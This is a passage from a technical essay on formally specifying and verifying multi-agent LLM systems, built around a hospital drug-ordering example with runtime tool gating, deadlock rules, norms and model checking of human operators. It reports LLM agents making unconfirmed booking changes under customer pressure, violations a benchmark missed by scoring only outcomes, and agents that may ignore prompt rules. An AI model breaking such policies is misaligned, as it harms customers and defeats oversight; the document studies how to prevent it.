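Nobody can run a type checker on a language model's decisions. Concordat, a Python library that Sikaroudi (2026) describes in *Concordat*, therefore enforces the protocol while the agent runs. Its introductory example is an agent that issues refunds:

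| State | Permitted step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Verify the customer's identity | Verified, or denied if the check fails |
| Verified | Propose a refund | Awaiting approval |
| Awaiting approval | A person approves or rejects | Refunded or denied |

At each turn, the library gives the language model only the tools that the current state permits. Before the identity check, the model has no tool for proposing a refund. If it tries to call one anyway, it gets an error and the call has no other effect. The model can request approval, but only a person can give it.

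Concordat checks the protocol as soon as a programmer defines it. Every state must be reachable and must have a path to a final state. The library also checks agents that extend an existing agent. If a programmer adds an instant refund that skips the approval, Concordat rejects the new agent and lists the steps the original required. A hospital could use the same check to let a children's ward add steps to D without removing H's approval.

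Sikaroudi tested the library on 50 airline customer-service tasks from a public benchmark, τ-bench. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking, but the simulated customers refused to say it the first time and told the agent to proceed. An ordinary agent with the policy in its prompt made unconfirmed changes in 13 of 50 tasks with GPT-4.1 and in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5, while the Concordat agent made none.

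The zero violation count was guaranteed because the same keyword test for "yes" controlled the tools and counted the violations. A reply of "yes, but not that one" would have passed the test. The ordinary agent's failures are better evidence. With cooperative customers, the agent running on Haiku broke no rules, so routine testing would have missed the problem. Under pressure, it committed violations in 13 tasks in the first run, but 8 of those tasks still got full marks because the benchmark scored only the final booking.

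Enforcement did not clearly reduce the number of completed tasks. With Haiku, the Concordat agent completed 105 runs and the comparison agent completed 112. With GPT-4.1, they completed 22 and 20 tasks, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Concordat covers one agent at a time, and Sikaroudi lists projection from a global protocol as a possible extension. The two techniques would work well together, since a global protocol could supply D's part and a library like Concordat could enforce it. *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models* (2026) also uses session types at the drafting stage, to constrain protocols that a language model writes.

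### Agents with interests of their own

A choreography is a single program that describes all the participants together and compiles into a separate program for each. ZipperGen borrows this style. In the standard form, described in *Choreographic Programming* (2026), the programmer also writes the messages that announce which branch an agent has taken.

Pact, a choreographic language by Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues (2026), in *Pact*, adds the reasons why an agent would take part. Their example is a book sale. The buyer sends a title, the seller replies with a price, the buyer announces whether it accepts, and the two exchange the book for the money. An ordinary choreography fixes how the seller works out the price and when the buyer accepts. A Pact protocol leaves both as free choices and adds two kinds of statement:

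- what each participant values, such as the quality of the book;
- which facts nobody in the exchange controls, so that each participant can supply its own beliefs about them.

The protocol then defines a game in the mathematical sense, which a program can analyse. In the book sale, a naive buyer takes a high price as a sign of quality. A seller that expects this charges a high price for any book. As the buyer reasons further ahead, it relies less on the price.

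Like the Nash equilibrium formula, this analysis is useful mainly when agents have different owners. A wholesaler's agent, for example, may gain by recommending larger orders. Gopinathan and colleagues describe Pact as preliminary, and they have not yet formalised its semantics or proved that its game models match its protocols.

| Approach | Guarantee | What the author must supply |
|---|---|---|
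| ZipperGen | No deadlock in the messages, if every action returns and every loop ends | A complete workflow, with an owner for each branch and loop |
| Multiparty session types | No unexpected messages and no deadlock, if the projection is correct | A global type that projection accepts, and a program for each agent that passes the type checker |
| Concordat | No tool call outside one agent's protocol | The agent's states and steps, and a reliable test for facts such as consent |
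| Pact | Matching sends and receives, as in other choreographies, though without a proof for Pact itself | The agents' choices, what they value, and beliefs about the world |

### Locks and scarce stock

None of these guarantees covers a lock that an agent takes during its own work. In ZipperGen, updating the patient record would be an `act` line. The theorem assumes that such a line will return, but in the deadlock between P and D over the record and the stock list, neither agent's line returns.

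A classical rule prevents this. The engineers number the shared resources, say 1 for the record and 2 for the stock list, and require every agent to take them in increasing order. If some agents were waiting in a circle, each would be waiting for a resource held by the next agent and numbered higher than any it held itself. The numbers would then keep rising around the circle and still return to where they began, which is impossible.

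*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on the dining philosophers problem, a well-known puzzle about sharing resources. Five agents sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs both of its forks to eat. When all five acted at once, the deadlock rate ranged from 25% with GPT-5.2 to 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that chose at random deadlocked in 13% of runs.

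Hasan and BusiReddyGari then gave the Gemini agents a rule that even-numbered agents take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left. This also makes a circle of waiting agents impossible, and none of the 20 runs deadlocked. Three rounds of discussion before each move worked equally well, but a single round barely helped, with deadlock in 87% of runs.

Twenty runs without a deadlock are still compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to 16%. The rule was in a prompt, so an agent could have ignored it. The hospital can do better by having the software that grants the locks refuse any request made out of order. The argument that rules out a circle of waiting agents then holds whatever the agents do. However, an agent that holds the stock list and then needs the record must release the list and start again.

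A protocol that avoids deadlock can still leave open who gets a scarce medicine. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, describes a similar problem with heating and electrical capacity in buildings, where approving requests one at a time encourages agents to claim shared capacity before others do. If the pharmacy has ten vials left and every order is acceptable on its own, the wards' agents would do best to reserve early. The protocol therefore needs an allocation rule, perhaps based on clinical urgency.

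### Protocols without a fixed order of messages

A global workflow may impose an order that nobody needs. BSPL (the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language) specifies instead what an agent must know before it may send each message. Christie, Singh and Chopra (2023), in *Kiko*, present a way to program agents with it. The hospital's protocol might look like this:

```
Ordering {
  roles P, C, H, D
  parameters out ID key, out order, out report, out decision

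  P -> C: Propose[out ID key, out order]
  C -> H: Report[in ID key, in order, out report]
  H -> D: Approve[in ID key, in order, in report, out decision]
  H -> P: Refuse[in ID key, in report, out decision]
}
```

Before sending a message, the sender must know every value marked `in` and must not know any value marked `out` or `nil`. Sending the message creates the `out` values but not the `nil` values. The `key` identifies one run of the protocol, and within that run each name can have only one value.

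Several of the hospital's rules follow from these marks. H cannot decide before it has the report. It cannot both approve and refuse, because the approval and refusal messages each create `decision`. P cannot change 5 mg to 10 mg under the same ID, so the new dose needs a new ID, report and approval.

Christie and colleagues give each agent an adapter, a piece of software that offers only the messages the agent may send now. If the agent tries to approve and refuse the same order at once, the adapter sends neither. Each adapter relies on its own agent's history, so the system needs no central controller. Messages can arrive late, twice or out of order without causing a violation.

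This freedom makes deadlock possible again. If `Report` required `decision` while `Approve` and `Refuse` required `report`, no agent could send any of the three messages. The protocol's designer therefore has to check it for liveness. In *Langshaw*, Singh, Christie and Chopra (2026) call BSPL unwieldy and offer a higher-level language, also called Langshaw, that comes with checks for safety and liveness and compiles into BSPL.

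Langshaw would also help with a problem from the game between H and D, in which H withdraws an approval just as D opens the cabinet. If the author declares that the two actions conflict, the safety check reports that both could succeed at once. The author can fix this by having both actions set the same value, such as `outcome`, and giving H priority over it, so that H's withdrawal wins.

### Rules that agents can break

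So far, software has stopped an agent from breaking the rules. This works for prohibitions, since software can block a message or keep a cabinet locked, but not for a duty to act, because software cannot make a pharmacist decide.

Multi-agent systems researchers have long specified these duties as norms, which include obligations, permissions and prohibitions. A commitment is an obligation that one agent owes to another, often under a condition. For example, if C reports a high-risk order, H owes C a decision.

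*Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025), which is about the language eFLINT, distinguishes what someone can physically do, what the rules permit, and what someone has the power to bring about. A pharmacist has the power to approve an order because clicking the button makes it approved. The hospital may forbid pharmacists to approve orders when off duty, but unless it also removes the power, an off-duty approval still counts and D may act on it.

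The Event Calculus is a logic for working out such facts from a record of events. Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis (2026), in *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation*, use a version that runs on live streams of messages, and have language models draft the rules. H's commitment could read:

```
initiatedAt(owes_decision(h, Order)=true, T) :-
    happensAt(report(c, h, Order), T).

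terminatedAt(owes_decision(h, Order)=true, T) :-
    happensAt(decide(h, Order), T).

initiatedAt(overdue(h, Order)=true, T) :-
    happensAt(timeout(Order), T),
    holdsAt(owes_decision(h, Order)=true, T).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". A report creates the debt, a decision ends it, and if the debt still exists when a clock signals a time-out, the decision is overdue. In the Event Calculus, a fact remains true until some event ends it, so the engineers don't need a rule to carry the debt from one minute to the next. Suppose C reports at 10:00, the clock signals at 10:30 and H decides at 10:40. The program infers that H owed a decision from 10:00 to 10:40 and that it was overdue from 10:30. No rule here ends `overdue`, so it stays true after H has decided. That may suit an audit record, but a live alarm would need a rule that ends `overdue`.

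The Event Calculus has an advantage over temporal logic after a breach. A temporal logic formula requiring a decision within 30 minutes is false of this run, whatever anyone does next. The Event Calculus rules still apply, and the engineers can add rules for what should follow, such as passing the order to a second pharmacist. Kouvaras and colleagues' examples include a sales protocol under which a merchant may be suspended for repeatedly sending unwanted quotes.

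### Which rules to make unbreakable

Ghoroghi uses the terms regimentation for making a violation impossible and enforcement for detecting and punishing it. The hospital should use regimentation for a rule if a breach could do irreversible harm and software can recognise the forbidden action before it happens. The approval requirement meets both conditions. The one-writer requirement does too, because two simultaneous writers can corrupt a patient's record and a lock can keep one of them out.

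Blocking an action may not prevent the outcome. Ghoroghi notes that a building system can refuse a command that would overheat a room, but the room may overheat anyway. Similarly, the hospital can stop its agents from switching off the medicine fridge, but it can't stop a nurse from leaving the door open. So besides blocking the command, the hospital needs to monitor the fridge's temperature and respond if it rises too far. It must also ensure that refusing a command leaves the equipment in a safe state.

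The specification should allow agents to break rules that require action or judgement, and should set a consequence for breaking them. H's duty to decide is one such rule. C's duty to explain clashes clearly is another, since no program can reliably recognise an unclear explanation, but a pharmacist can ask for a better one.

A fine works only on an agent that values what it would lose. Older research could assume this, because the researchers built the agents' motives themselves. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that the mechanisms behind a language model's behaviour may be unknown. When the offender is a language model, it is therefore safer to choose consequences that work whatever the agent values. For example, if C repeatedly marks dangerous orders as routine, the hospital can send all of C's orders to H. If a supplier owns C, the supplier can be fined.

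Some rules should be stricter for agents than for people. If a patient's heart stops and no pharmacist answers, a rule that always requires approval could lead to the patient's death. The hospital could let a doctor open the cabinet under their own name and have every such case reviewed the next day, while D would still be unable to open it without approval.

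## Specifying the human's part

The approval requirement makes a pharmacist responsible for the safety of every high-risk order, but the model so far includes only a few moves for H, such as waiting, approving and refusing. It doesn't describe what H knows, what H believes the buttons do, or which mistakes H might make. So the system could satisfy the approval requirement on every trace even if H approved orders without reading them.

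### Absent people and perfect people

The simplest model of a person allows any action that the screen accepts, at any time. This is enough to check the approval requirement, since the cabinet stays locked until H approves, whatever else H clicks. But it doesn't suit a goal such as "no patient receives a harmful dose", because the model checker will report that H can approve one. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012) note in *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking* that in some systems an operator can always cause a failure, as a pilot can always crash an aircraft. Engineers can learn little from such a counterexample about what the person was trying to do or what to change.

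The opposite simplification is to assume that the person catches every error. *System Architecture and Operational Principles for a Configurable Clinical Decision Support System* describes a tool that recommends drug doses. In a test on 60 simulated patients, four of its interventions were harmful because its checks had missed errors such as a mislabelled sample. As a safeguard, the paper proposes that a clinician see the warnings and have the final say on every recommendation. But if the checks miss a wrong label, the clinician may get no warning and reads the same label. In epistemic logic, K_H `mislabelled` ("the clinician knows the sample is mislabelled") is then false. The clinician's final say helps only with errors for which they have some evidence.

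A person's errors may also depend on the agents' errors. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a review of the field by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, describes automation bias, in which operators come to rely on automation and check its information less carefully. Suppose C misses one clash in 1,000 and H, working alone, would miss one in ten. If the misses are independent, one clash in 10,000 gets past both. But H reads C's report first, and if a clean report makes H miss nine in ten of the clashes C missed, nine in 10,000 get past both.

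An operator does more than approve orders. *Toward an Integrated Model Checking, Theorem Proving and Simulation Framework*, by Bass, Bolton and colleagues, lists the usual duties: monitoring the system, making small adjustments, diagnosing unusual problems, programming the automation and taking over in an emergency. For all of these, the operator needs a roughly correct idea of how the system behaves.

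### The MD-88 autopilot

An operator's *mental model* is their set of beliefs about how a system behaves. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, proposed describing both the system and a plausible mental model of it as state machines. A model checker then runs the two side by side and searches for a sequence of events after which they disagree.

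His example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed the autopilot's capture function to stop the climb there. As the plane got close, the autopilot switched to a levelling-off mode and disarmed capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode, and nothing now limited the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and the plane levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The only sign that capture was off had been a display window that changed from "ALT" to blank.

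Two variables describe the real autopilot and a third describes the pilot's belief:

- `pitch_mode` is how the plane is flying: `vert_speed` (climbing at a set rate), `ias` (climbing at a set airspeed), `alt_cap` (levelling off) or `alt_hold` (holding its altitude).
- `capture_armed` is true if the capture function is armed.
- `ideal_capture` is true if, according to the pilot's mental model, the plane will stop at the set altitude.

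In the pilot's mental model, the pitch mode determines how the plane climbs, and capture determines whether the climb has a limit. Once on, capture stays on until the plane reaches the target altitude or the pilot turns it off. The model omits the levelling-off mode, which is reasonable because a pilot may regard it as a detail of how capture works.

| Event | Real autopilot | Pilot's mental model |
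|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects `vert_speed`, `ias` or `alt_hold` | `pitch_mode` takes that value | No change |
| Pilot presses the capture button | `capture_armed` flips | `ideal_capture` flips |
| Plane gets near the altitude | If capture is armed, `pitch_mode` becomes `alt_cap` and `capture_armed` becomes false | No change |
| Plane arrives at the altitude | If capture is armed or the plane is levelling off, `pitch_mode` becomes `alt_hold` and `capture_armed` becomes false | `ideal_capture` becomes false |

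The real autopilot will stop the climb if capture is armed or the plane is already levelling off. The two machines therefore agree as long as this invariant holds:

ideal_capture = (capture_armed ∨ pitch_mode = alt_cap)

The model checker Murφ found a violation in 0.24 seconds:

| Event | `pitch_mode` | `capture_armed` | `ideal_capture` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `vert_speed` | false | false |
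| Pilot presses the capture button | `vert_speed` | true | true |
| Plane gets near the altitude | `alt_cap` | false | true |
| Pilot selects `vert_speed` | `vert_speed` | false | true |

This is what happened to the crew. Rushby built the model to explain the method and writes that he has "no idea" whether it matches the real autopilot. The model is also an over-approximation, since it includes physically impossible sequences such as reaching the altitude before getting near it.

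Rushby found the pilot's expectation hard to write in temporal logic, so he put it into a second state machine. The property "arming capture leads to holding the altitude" needs an exception for a pilot who turns capture off. It would also need a model of climbing and altitude, whereas the invariant compares only modes.

#### Three repairs

Leveson and Palmer had already examined this case by hand and proposed a repair. Rushby translated the repair into his model and found that the machines agreed only after two more changes.

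1. Leveson and Palmer's repair keeps capture armed until the autopilot starts to hold an altitude. Murφ found a new surprise: if the pilot selects `alt_hold` partway up, the autopilot disarms capture, but the pilot still expects it to be on.
2. Rushby let `alt_hold` suspend capture without disarming it. In the next trace, the pilot presses the capture button again while the plane is levelling off. The pilot now believes capture is off, but the plane goes on levelling off.
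3. He then had the model ignore the capture button during levelling off. Murφ reported no errors after exploring seven states in 0.23 seconds.

The third repair works only if pilots know that the button does nothing during levelling off. In the code, the new condition blocks the whole button rule, including the part that changes `ideal_capture`, so the pilot in the model has this knowledge, although the original mental model had no levelling-off mode. If a pilot pressed the button and believed that it had worked, `ideal_capture` would become false while capture remained armed, and the invariant would fail again. The airline would have to train pilots to know that the button has no effect in this mode or make it obvious in the cockpit.

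Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that can flip `ideal_capture` at any moment. This produced many errors. He then added a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, had the pilot look at it before every action, and checked for agreement only after the pilot's actions. Murφ found no errors in that version.

### What the pharmacist thinks an approval covers

The same method works for the hospital. Suppose its engineers build the version in which an approval survives a later amendment, but H believes an approval covers only the order as H saw it. Let `approved` be true if D may dispense the order as it now stands, and let `expected` be the value `approved` would have if the system worked as H believes.

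| Event | `approved` | `expected` |
|---|---|---|
| H approves | Becomes true | Becomes true |
| H refuses or withdraws | Becomes false | Becomes false |
| P changes the dose | No change | Becomes false |
| P corrects a spelling mistake | No change | No change |

The invariant is

approved = expected

and three events are enough to break it:

| Event | `approved` | `expected` |
|---|---|---|
| P proposes 5 mg | false | false |
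| H approves | true | true |
| P changes the dose to 10 mg | true | false |

D may now dispense 10 mg. H has made no mistake, and each agent has followed its rules. H may not know about the change, since a pharmacist who believes that an amendment cancels the approval has no reason to watch for one.

Cancelling the approval after every amendment would fix this problem but make the invariant fail in the other direction. If P corrected a spelling mistake, `approved` would become false and `expected` would stay true, so H would believe the medicine was on its way while D waited for a second approval. To satisfy this mental model, the system has to cancel approvals only after changes that matter clinically. Ordinary software could identify these changes by comparing the medicine, dose, route and timing before and after each amendment. If a language model identified them instead, the engineers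 would have to allow for its errors.

A light like the one in the cockpit would not be enough in the hospital. It works for the autopilot because the pilot takes the dangerous step and looks at the light first. In the hospital, P can amend the order and D can dispense it without H doing anything. The invariant therefore has to hold when D dispenses, whether or not H is looking at the screen.

The engineers also have to decide whose beliefs to write down. They could ask several pharmacists what happens to an approval after a change, and check the design against each common answer. Rushby suggests checking pilots' mental model of one aircraft against the autopilot of another, to find what they need to learn when they switch. The hospital could likewise check its old ordering system's rules against the new design. Rushby also suggests formalising the instruction manual, which may be wrong even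 if the pharmacists have learned it perfectly.

Operators can also forget what they have learned. Bolton and colleagues review work by Javaux, who started with everything an operator needs to know and let the rarely used parts fade. The resulting mental model led to confusion about an autopilot in unusual conditions. If approved orders are rarely amended, a pharmacist may have learned the rule for amendments in training and forgotten it by the time it matters.

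#### What the screen has to show

A display can itself cause a false belief. In another case from the review, researchers checked an infusion pump, which delivers medicine into a vein. The top line of its screen was supposed to show one of three messages exactly when the pump was delivering:

AG(infusing ↔ (top line = message 1 ∨ message 2 ∨ message 3))

The check failed, because pressing a function key could replace the message while the medicine was still flowing.

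The hospital needs a similar formula for C's reports. Suppose the software sends H an empty report whenever C fails to answer, and H takes an empty report to mean that there are no clashes. The screen should show "no clashes found" if and only if C completed its check and found none, and a different message if the check failed. This formula keeps H from mistaking a failed check for one that found no clashes, though C's judgement may still be wrong.

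### Formalising a procedure

A *task model* describes what a person does with the system, whereas a mental model describes how that person thinks it works. Task models are usually based on the procedures that human-factors engineers already write. *A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models* (Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass, 2011) presents a language for these models, the Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM), and a program that translates them for a model checker.

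An EOFM task is a tree. Activities divide into smaller activities and finally into single actions, such as pressing a key. H's review of a high-risk order might look like this:

| Activity | May start when | Finished when | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the order | The order and C's report are on the screen | The screen has recorded a decision | Read the order, read the report and decide, in that order |
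| Decide | H has read both | The screen has recorded a decision | Exactly one of "approve" and "refuse" |

An activity can also have a condition for repeating it. Nine operators, including "in that order" and "exactly one of", determine how many of the activity's parts a person carries out and whether those parts can overlap.

At any moment an activity is ready, executing or done. It moves from ready to executing when its place in the tree allows it, its starting condition is true and its finishing condition is false. It moves from executing to done when the person has carried out enough of its parts and its finishing condition is true. If the finishing condition is already true, a ready activity goes straight to done. In the hospital, this would happen if a second pharmacist had already decided, and H would then read nothing.

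Checking the system with this model can show that a correct procedure is unsafe. Bolton and colleagues used the example of a driver with a simple cruise control. The requirement was that the car never be moving at the junction when the light is red. In the counterexample, retold in the later review, the driver sets the cruise control and then accelerates to get ahead of a merging car. When the light turns red, the driver takes a foot off the accelerator. The car slows to the cruising speed and holds it through the junction, even though all of the driver's actions fit the task model.

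### Generating mistakes systematically

A procedure describes what people should do, and engineers who add mistakes by hand will add only those they think of. For their 2012 method, Bolton and colleagues therefore had a program replace every action in a task model with a small structure that also allows mistakes. At each point the person can:

- carry out the correct action;
- leave it out;
- repeat it;
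- do something else, either as well or instead.

A counter limits the total number of mistakes in a run. The error categories come from Erik Hollnagel, who classified errors by how they visibly depart from a plan, whatever their cause. Single mistakes combine into more complicated ones, such as doing two steps in the wrong order.

#### A radiation machine

They tested the method on a model loosely based on the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed several patients in the 1980s. The machine has an electron mode and an X-ray mode, and the X-ray mode uses about 100 times the beam current. A metal spreader has to be in place to weaken and spread the X-ray beam. The safety requirement is

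G ¬(beam fired ∧ power at X-ray level ∧ spreader out of place)

With an operator who made no mistakes, the requirement held. The model checker needed 0.90 seconds and visited 1,648 states. When Bolton and colleagues allowed one mistake, it found a counterexample after 44.11 seconds:

1. The patient needs electron treatment, but the operator presses X instead of E. The machine moves the spreader into place and sets the power to the X-ray level.
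2. The operator sees the wrong data on the screen and goes back.
3. The operator presses E. The spreader moves out of place at once, but the power takes a moment to fall.
4. The operator confirms the data, the machine reports that the beam is ready, and the operator fires it at X-ray power with no spreader.

The operator noticed the mistake and corrected it as the procedure requires, and the correction exposed a delay in the machine. Bolton and colleagues changed the design so that the beam becomes ready only when the power is at the right level. The new design satisfied the requirement with up to one mistake, in a check that took 47.06 seconds and covered 114,708 states. Checks with up to two, three and four mistakes gave the same result.

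They could also tell the checker to ignore a particular mistake. When they excluded pressing X instead of E, the original design was safe against any other single mistake, which helps the engineers see exactly what the repair has to prevent.

The hospital should look for the same pattern. Suppose H approves the wrong order in a list, notices a second later and withdraws the approval. In the small game between H and D, the withdrawal fails if D tries the cabinet at the same moment. A task model that leaves out human mistakes might never produce this case, because H would have no reason to withdraw.

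#### The limits of generated mistakes

The number of states grew exponentially with the number of mistakes allowed. Even a test task with two actions exceeded the computer's 16 GB of memory when the person could choose from 16 actions and make eight mistakes. The method also omits timing errors, such as acting too early or too late, so it would not generate a case where a pharmacist decides after the patient needed the medicine.

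The model checker could also miss a hazard because it abandons a path when the person in the model reaches a situation that the task model does not cover. Bolton and colleagues point out that real operators would try something else, start again or move to another task. If a screen froze, for example, the checker could abandon the path just before a real pharmacist would begin to improvise.

Bolton and Bass, in *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, instead generate mistakes from lapses of attention. A distracted person may start, repeat or finish a whole activity when the conditions for doing so are not met. One such lapse can make H skip the entire review, whereas the earlier method would have to combine several omitted actions to produce the same mistake. They used their method to find a problem with programming a pump for pain medicine.

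The choice of method affects which failures engineers find. Bolton, Molinaro and Houser (2019) reported in *A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior* that neither of the two earlier methods could reproduce the failures the other had found in the radiation machine and the pain pump. Their new method covers both kinds of mistake, and it also revealed previously unknown failures in the firing procedures of an Apache helicopter.

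### A pump that was too complicated to check

The radiation machine has five relevant keys, and its operator never types a number. Bolton and Bass, in *Building a Formal Model of a Human-interactive System*, tried to model a commercial pain pump that looks almost as simple, with eight buttons, a key lock and a small screen. But its operator enters doses, delays, rates and limits, each with a large range of possible values. Translating the first model into the checker's internal form took more than 24 hours, and the check then ran out of memory.

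A reduced version took about 5.9 hours, of which 5.4 went on the translation. To get there, Bolton and Bass had to remove:

- all but a few of the possible prescriptions;
- the choice between millilitres, milligrams and micrograms;
- clearing air from the tube and delivering the first dose;
- the lock and the security code;
- the blank screen and the alert that follow when the operator does nothing.

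These cuts removed some details that a person might well get wrong. Someone who confuses milligrams with micrograms gets the dose wrong by a factor of 1,000, and no check of the reduced model could find that mistake. The hospital should therefore use its hazard analysis to decide what to leave out. It could keep the units and replace the full range of doses with three values: too low, correct and too high.

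### Contracts for people

Another approach is to give the person a contract like the agents' contracts. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) does this for a pilot and a program that monitors an aircraft's position sensors. The program must report a sensor as unreliable if its error is in the dangerous range, and must not do so if the error is normal. The pilot must accept or reject each alert within a set time. A tool then checks whether the contracts together imply the requirements for the whole system.

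Ganeriwala and colleagues next let the pilot break the contract by leaving an alert unanswered. Two system requirements failed. The first requires the pilot to respond. The second allows the aircraft to use an unreliable sensor only if the pilot has rejected the alert, the sensor has only just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available a step earlier. In the two-step counterexample, the program finds the active sensor unreliable and recommends a reliable one, the pilot does not respond, and the aircraft continues with the unreliable sensor.

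Another rule lets the program switch sensors by itself if the pilot doesn't respond within five seconds. Ganeriwala and colleagues do not report repeating the formal check with this rule in place. The program also learns which less serious alerts the pilot wants to see, but the formal model leaves out this learning. In the experiments a script played the pilot, so the results show that the program can learn fixed preferences, but not that real pilots would fulfil the pilot's contract.

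The hospital could write a contract in which H decides within 30 minutes, provided that no more than a set number of orders arrive per hour. Its engineers should then check the design with and without H's guarantee. If H never answers, the completion requirement may fail, but the approval requirement must still hold. The aircraft's five-second rule would be dangerous here if it let D treat H's silence as approval. A safer rule would pass the order to a second pharmacist. That pharmacist may also be busy, so the engineers need to check the case in which nobody answers.

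Clinical workflows can involve more people than this. Mercer, Pierson and Butler (2024), in an abstract for the *2024 MCBK North American chapter meeting*, describe a system for monitoring patients at home, with the work divided between patients, an AI system and clinicians. They draw the workflow as a diagram, which a program translates for the model checker SPIN. The requirement is that someone stay aware enough of the patient's risk to act on it. Any fault SPIN finds appears on the original diagram, so medical staff can criticise the design without reading its code.

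### Whether human behaviour can be modelled

The models in this section differ in how much they assume about people. The comparison below draws mainly on the two surveys of methods by Bolton and colleagues and on their 2012 work.

| Model of the person | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any action at any time | Every failure that a person could cause | Many of the actions are ones nobody would take |
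| Mental model | Places where the system will surprise its operator | Someone has to guess the operator's beliefs |
| Task model | Correct procedures that lead to harm | It contains no mistakes |
| Task model with generated mistakes | Harmful mistakes that nobody anticipated | The number of states can grow very quickly |
| Cognitive model | Mistakes together with their mental causes | It misses any cause that its builders left out |

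Cognitive models include rules for how a person chooses and abandons goals. In one example from the review, a customer at a cash machine wants money and also wants the card back. The customer achieves the main goal when the money appears, and leaves without the card. A machine that returns the card before the money avoids this problem. H could similarly approve an order and walk away with the patient's record still open. If the open record stays locked, no agent can write to it.

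According to the review, the psychologist Donald Norman found that people's mental models are incomplete, unstable, hard to run in their heads and without firm boundaries, which suggests that they are hard to formalise. A variable such as `expected`, which is always either true or false, does not describe a pharmacist's mind.

Rushby replies that he is looking for designs that invite errors, and does not need to predict what any particular operator will think. For this purpose, a belief only has to be plausible. If a reasonable pharmacist could believe that a new dose cancels the old approval, the three-event trace is a good reason to change the design, even if many pharmacists know better. He also accepts that his method does not address some problems, such as an operator having too much to attend to.

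This reply justifies acting on a counterexample, but it gives much less support to a result of "no errors found", which covers only the beliefs and mistakes that the engineers included. The hospital can't use that result to argue that pharmacists will never be surprised, and still needs to watch real pharmacists use a prototype. Rushby likewise recommends his method as an addition to experiments with people.

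The best-known successes also began with failures that had already happened. Rushby knew about the altitude overshoot when he chose the pilot's beliefs, and the radiation machine was based on one whose failures were known. There is some evidence, though less, that these methods find new faults. Rushby's second trace revealed a problem with a repair that two experts had proposed after examining the design by hand, and the 2019 method found new failures in the helicopter procedures.

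Language-model agents add a difficulty because H also has beliefs about C's judgement, for example that C is good at spotting allergies. No state machine describes that judgement, so a model checker can't compare it with H's belief. The hospital can instead measure how often C misses an allergy and tell its pharmacists. Model checking is still useful for H's beliefs about the ordinary software around C, such as what an approval covers, what an empty report means and whether a withdrawal takes effect in time.

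## Checking the design before it is built

The hospital now has formulas for its requirements and a model of its agents, messages and pharmacist, which is all it needs to run a model checker. The checker's search is simple enough to do by hand on a small model, but it becomes difficult for larger systems because models grow much faster than the systems they describe.

### How a model checker searches

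The most direct method visits every reachable state. The checker keeps a table of the states it has found and a queue of those it has still to examine. Both begin with the starting state, and the checker repeats three steps until the queue is empty:

1. Take the first state from the queue.
2. If the state breaks a requirement, or if nothing can happen next although work remains, stop and report it.
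3. Otherwise, work out every state that can follow. Add the new ones to the table and the queue, each with a note of the state it came from.

For the race between P and D to write to the patient record, the search finds all nine states in this order:

| Steps from the start | New states |
|---|---|
| 0 | (idle, idle) |
| 1 | (ready, idle), (idle, ready) |
| 2 | (writing, idle), (ready, ready), (idle, writing) |
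| 3 | (writing, ready), (ready, writing) |
| 4 | (writing, writing) |

The last state breaks the one-writer requirement. The checker follows the notes backwards to recover a five-state trace like the one the engineers found on paper. No shorter counterexample exists, because the checker examines every state three steps away before any state four steps away.

This search examines one state at a time, so a requirement about past events needs a variable that records them. For the approval requirement, the engineers add a variable that becomes true when H approves an order and stays true. The checker then looks for a state in which D dispenses a high-risk order while the variable is false.

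A liveness failure is a run that goes on forever, and in a finite model such a run must revisit a state. The counterexample is therefore a path that leads into a loop. SPIN, a model checker designed for communication protocols, finds these paths with two nested searches. For the completion requirement, the outer search finds a state with an order pending, and the inner search looks for a path back to that state on which the order stays pending. In the version with the lock, SPIN would find the loop in which P keeps writing and D never gets a turn. If the engineers assume that every agent that keeps asking for the record eventually gets it, SPIN excludes that loop and looks for others.

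PRISM has to calculate probabilities, so it solves equations. Suppose C passes 0.1% of dangerous orders to D as routine, sends 9.9% to H and blocks the other 90%, and P resubmits every blocked order unchanged. Let *x* be the probability that a dangerous order eventually reaches D without H seeing it. If C's verdicts on repeated attempts are independent,

*x* = 0.001 + 0.9*x*, so *x* = 0.01.

The resubmissions raise the risk to ten times C's miss rate. Testing C alone would not reveal this. The hospital could fix the problem by sending every resubmitted order to H.

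### State explosion

C's PRISM module has five local states, and a failed check would add a sixth. If P, H and D also have six each, a single order has 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations of local states, which a laptop can search almost instantly.

But a hospital handles many orders at once. Three independent orders have about 2.2 billion combinations (1,296³), and four have about 2.8 trillion. A channel that holds up to three in-transit messages of two kinds has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible contents, so each such channel can multiply the total by 15. Not all of these combinations are reachable, but often a large number are.

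The largest model that Xia and colleagues checked had 7.7 million states, and checking it took 45 seconds. At that rate, 2.2 billion states would take about three and a half hours, and 2.8 trillion would take more than six months.

### Ways to make the search smaller

The three orders compete for the patient record, the stock and the pharmacist's attention, and this is how races and deadlocks arise. The hospital therefore can't check just one order, which would take only 1,296 states. The engineers need a smaller search that still includes the competition, and every way of getting one has a drawback.

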